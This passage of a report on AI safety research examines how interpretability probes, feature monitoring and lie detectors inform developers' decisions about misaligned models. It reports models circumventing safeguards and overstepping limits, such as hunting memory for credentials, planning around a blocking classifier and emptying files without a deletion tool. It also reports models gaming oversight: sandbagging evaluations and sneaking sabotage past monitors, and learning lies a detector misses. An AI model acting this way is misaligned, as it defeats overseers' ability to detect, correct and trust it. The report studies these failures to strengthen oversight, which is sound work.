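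The larger and more varied training data may explain some of the rest, but the researchers haven't separated its effects from those of other differences, such as which questions they asked. The best evidence that the data matters comes from the sabotage tests, where the probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples.

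## Acting on what an internal check finds

An internal check usually leaves the developer with a suspicion. For example, a probe gives a high score to a denial, or a description of an activation refers to a grader that does not appear in the model's reasoning. The developer can then look for behaviour that confirms the suspicion, edit a feature out of the model, correct the training data, retrain, or restrict who may use the model. Some of these responses are far more expensive than others, and those need much stronger evidence.

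Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. Its internal check raises an alarm on 90% of models with such a goal and on 10% of models without one. After an alarm,

odds of a hidden goal = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. That easily justifies a week of further testing, but few companies would abandon a model over it. The 10% is also hard to measure for large models, because developers train only a few of them and can't be sure which ones have no hidden goal.

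| Response | What the evidence has to establish | Cost if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search for confirming behaviour | Roughly where to look | Testers' time |
| Edit the feature out | The bad behaviour depends on the feature, and useful behaviour mostly doesn't | A damaged model |
| Correct the training data | Which data taught the fault | Some useful data |
| Retrain | The fault comes from a part of training that the developer can change | Another training run |
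| Restrict or withhold the model | The risk is serious, to the satisfaction of people who didn't run the check | Lost revenue and lost benefits to users |

Editing a model's features can change its behaviour in unexpected ways, a less obvious risk than the loss of accuracy that ablation caused in SHIFT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When researchers weakened the feature by steering, the model stuck to ordinary means. Strengthening it moderately also reduced the searching, because the model often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made bad actions more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

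Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. If so, a developer who deletes a feature because it accompanies bad behaviour might delete part of what makes the model refuse. Before editing a feature, the developer needs to know what it does in the situations that matter, which they can't learn from its name alone.

Correcting the data can be easier. Anthropic's researchers struggled to attribute changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour during later training to particular features. But they traced some of the aggressive behaviour to training data that had rewarded very similar actions, sometimes just by searching for a phrase or command. In the Opus 4.6 audit, a description of activations also led researchers to the mistranslated prompts behind the language switching. The internal finding only has to suggest what to search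 for, because researchers can then check it against the data.

### Evidence that other people can understand

Withholding a model usually requires the agreement of executives, and perhaps regulators, who know little about activations. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, 2025) that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade them.

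Greenblatt imagines a well-tested internal method indicating that an action would have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, where people can't see how the action would cause them even after an explanation. He doesn't expect this to trigger a strong response, however good the theory and experiments behind the method are. He thinks the same of decoded deceptive reasoning, or a probe that responds more strongly when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. In his view, the evidence must ultimately include behaviour that many people can understand to justify costly action, and even this may not be enough.

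This would limit internal checks just where overseers most want them. Debate between models might help people understand subtler misbehaviour, but a sufficiently capable model could act in ways that nobody can explain to a human audience. According to Greenblatt, it could then get away with bad actions without producing evidence that would convince people. (He allows that internal evidence might persuade AIs, if they are making the important decisions by then.)

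He still sees several uses for it. An internal method could lead testers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or help people understand why an action is bad. Testers shouldn't search too aggressively, since enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of behaviour people have already seen. For example, if a model sabotages alignment research, its activations might help show whether it did so because it is misaligned.

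Other uses don't depend on convincing outsiders. Employees who trust the method can tighten the precautions around a suspect model, and researchers can test whether a proposed fix stops the alarm. A company could also commit in advance, possibly in a binding contract, to how it will respond to an alarm. Committing in advance seems underrated, because people would then argue about the method's reliability before a product is waiting for release.

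One reply to Greenblatt is that internal and behavioural evidence will converge. If a method correctly reads a model's plan, the plan should predict what the model does, and testers can check the predictions. Greenblatt accepts something close to this in a footnote, saying that malign reasoning read from a model's internals could suffice if it also predicts the model's behaviour well. In the example above, suppose testers follow up the alarm and find a behaviour that is 20 times as common in models with a hidden goal as in models without one. If the alarm and the behaviour are independent given whether the model has a hidden goal, the odds that it has one rise from 0.18 to about 3.7, or a probability of 79%.

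However, behavioural evidence is least likely to agree with internal findings in the cases that motivate internal checks. If a model misbehaves only in situations testers can't create, they won't see any behaviour that matches the internal finding.

Greenblatt's prediction is also about people, and his essay offers little evidence for it. Patients accept surgery based on scans they can't read, because such scans have a record of being right. An internal method might earn similar trust, but it would first need a record of being right about real models. That is hard to build while nobody knows for certain which of them are misaligned.

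### One layer among several

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued against the view, which he once held, that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He said people were noticing the deep flaws of black-box methods and overlooking equally deep ones in interpretability. Interpretability is appealing as a safeguard because a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, while faking its internal processing seems much harder.

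Many of Nanda's reasons are familiar from sparse autoencoders, which miss things and can't be checked against a known right answer. He adds that models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but isn't sure. Proving that something is absent is also very hard. If a researcher understands 99% of a model and finds no deception, it could be in the other 1%. He was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

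He concluded that, without a breakthrough, neither internal nor black-box methods would give high reliability against superintelligent systems. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had limited confidence in this view because it is a forecast about research, and large numbers of AI researchers might change the outcome.

Nanda still wanted internal checks as one layer of defence. Suppose an output monitor misses 20% of bad actions, a probe misses 40%, and an alarm from either is enough to stop the action. If their misses are independent, only 8% of bad actions get past both, so the probe can be useful even though it misses twice as many as the monitor. But if the probe catches only actions that the monitor also catches, 20% still get through and the probe only adds false alarms.

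In December 2025 Nanda's team published a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability in the same spirit. The team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on concrete safety problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps.

The results published in 2026 mostly support this modest view, and none comes near 99.9%. Probes that need little compute work as a first filter for misuse, and researchers have used descriptions of activations to form hypotheses that they then confirmed by other means. AuditBench is a good argument for the team's emphasis on measurement, because several internal tools that looked informative in separate tests did little to help the agent using them.

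Later evidence weakens Nanda's judgement that reading a model's chain of thought is an easier and probably better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

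This makes a layer that doesn't depend on written reasoning more valuable. It doesn't show that current probes would catch what those monitors missed.

### Looking, choosing and penalising

If a developer tries to remove a fault by rewarding the model for a low score on a detector, the detector can become unreliable, because the model gets the same reward whether the fault is gone or only hidden from the detector.

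The danger depends on how the developer uses the check's output. If people only look at it, the model gets no reward for changing it. If they keep adjusting the training until the check stops flagging a problem, the model is under some indirect pressure to change the output, but much less than if the output were part of the reward. Anthropic describes a similar practice for Mythos Preview, saying it sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitoring had revealed but never used the features' activations as a direct training signal.

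A developer can also train several versions of a model and release one that passes the check. Suppose 20% of the versions are bad, and the detector flags 70% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Among the versions that pass, 7.3% are bad, down from 20%. But the same detector won't catch any of these remaining bad versions, since it has already passed them, so the developer needs a different check to audit the model it chose.

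Penalising the signal during training applies far more pressure, because training can adjust the whole model, step by step, towards a lower score. A developer who does this needs at least a second detector that was not used in training, ideally one that could fail for different reasons.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025) introduces SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a method that uses a lie detector during training but lets it influence the model only indirectly. In preference learning, labellers choose the better of two responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If a labeller believes a plausible lie, training rewards lying. Experts could catch more lies, but having them check everything would cost too much.

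SOLiD uses the detector to decide what the experts check:

1. Researchers train a probe on responses with labels for truthful and deceptive.
2. The probe scores each response that needs a preference label.
3. Responses above a threshold go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who is easier to fool.
4. The labels train a reward model, which then scores the model's responses during reinforcement learning.

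The detector does not score the model's responses in step 4. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model (the KL penalty) also makes the model less likely to evade the detector in unusual ways.

Cundy and Gleave's experiments use DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes each example as having a system prompt containing sensitive and ordinary facts, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave found that reinforcement learning produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Otherwise, models could learn to lie in ways that the detector missed. They also examined one example closely and showed that the detector relied heavily on whether an answer was true, but also used some superficial cues that a person could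 exploit when writing an answer.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (June 2026), researchers at FAR.AI tested the same method on Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They measured undetected deception, or how often a response was deceptive and got past the detector. At thresholds that caught at least 80% of the lies in the fine-tuning data, this rate fell reliably as models got larger. At the strictest threshold, which caught 99% of those lies, the rate was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest.

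The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the detector had kept catching 99% of lies after training, even a model that lied in every response would have had an undetected deception rate of only 1%. So the detector must have missed a much larger share of the trained models' lies than of the lies in the original data.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper variant that gives flagged responses a negative reward without asking a trusted labeller, did almost as well as the full method here. Its success depends on the detector rarely flagging honest responses, because no labeller corrects those errors.

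False positives are the main practical problem. At thresholds that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama 70B and 1.9% for Qwen 32B, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. If 5% of the responses that need labels are deceptive, the Llama detector trained on DolusChat would send about 4.8% of all responses to the trusted labeller. The worst Qwen detector would send 68%, so using it would save the developer little labelling.

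Training the detector on text from other models caused similar problems. When researchers used that detector on an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses, it flagged over half of the truthful ones at strict thresholds. Training it on the model's own responses reduced the problem. The FAR.AI researchers consider matching the training data to the responses being checked the most important choice a developer makes.

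DolusChat's lies are all contextual falsehoods, and the researchers expect an output monitor to detect these better than the probe does. The experiments therefore test whether training with an internal detector can work at all, but not whether it would work on introspective falsehoods.

### Internal findings in release decisions

In 2026, several developers described how they decided whether to release a model. These accounts are self-reported, and outsiders mostly can't repeat the internal analyses because they have no access to the models' activations.

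Anthropic's April account of Claude Mythos Preview has the most detail. During training, researchers regularly sampled transcripts and measured how strongly certain sparse autoencoder features were active, such as those for deception and reward hacking. They flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped these transcripts, and people removed groups where, for example, the model was only writing fiction, then read the most worrying of the rest.

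In one flagged episode, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so a reviewer who saw only the result might have approved it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally binding.

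The researchers also examined sessions in which early versions broke rules. In some, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active although the text was ambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. Another session shows why such conclusions need care. After a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but descriptions from a tool that puts activations into words suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features tracked the act of getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

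Anthropic changed the training several times in response to this kind of misbehaviour and reports that the final model behaves much better. It restricted the release to a small group of partners because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, not because of this misbehaviour.

It had also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which combined about a dozen quick assessments, including a behavioural audit and tests of a version whose evaluation awareness had been suppressed. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared later, during monitored internal use, partly because the tests had included too few long sessions like those in which it occurred. Nanda's point about proving absence applies here, although the review relied on much more than interpretability.

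Findings were similar for later Claude models. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour but said the trend should be watched closely.

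Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, places its white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. This suggests that they play a supporting role, helping to show how far the behavioural tests can be trusted. The card rates the alignment risk as "very low". By the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

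OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions no analysis of activations, but it only summarises a longer document. The evidence it describes is behavioural. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI monitors full trajectories, including the chain of thought, and an alignment evaluation can block internal use of a model. After describing how Astra might evade its monitors, OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Internal checks are an obvious candidate for such methods.

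Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, and sets out protocols for detecting when a model reaches them. An internal check could help by showing that a model is hiding an ability during a test.

The year's events fit Greenblatt's prediction fairly well. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August only under new safety and security requirements. Anthropic also raised its risk rating after incidents that anyone could understand, while its internal findings led to less disruptive responses, such as repairing parts of the training.

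But none of these cases combined strong internal evidence of misalignment with clean behaviour, so they don't test his claim directly. Claude Opus 4.7 may come closest. According to All Things How, a technology website, Anthropic found that suppressing this model's internal recognition of tests increased its deceptive behaviour more than it did in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work, and released the model without fully resolving it.
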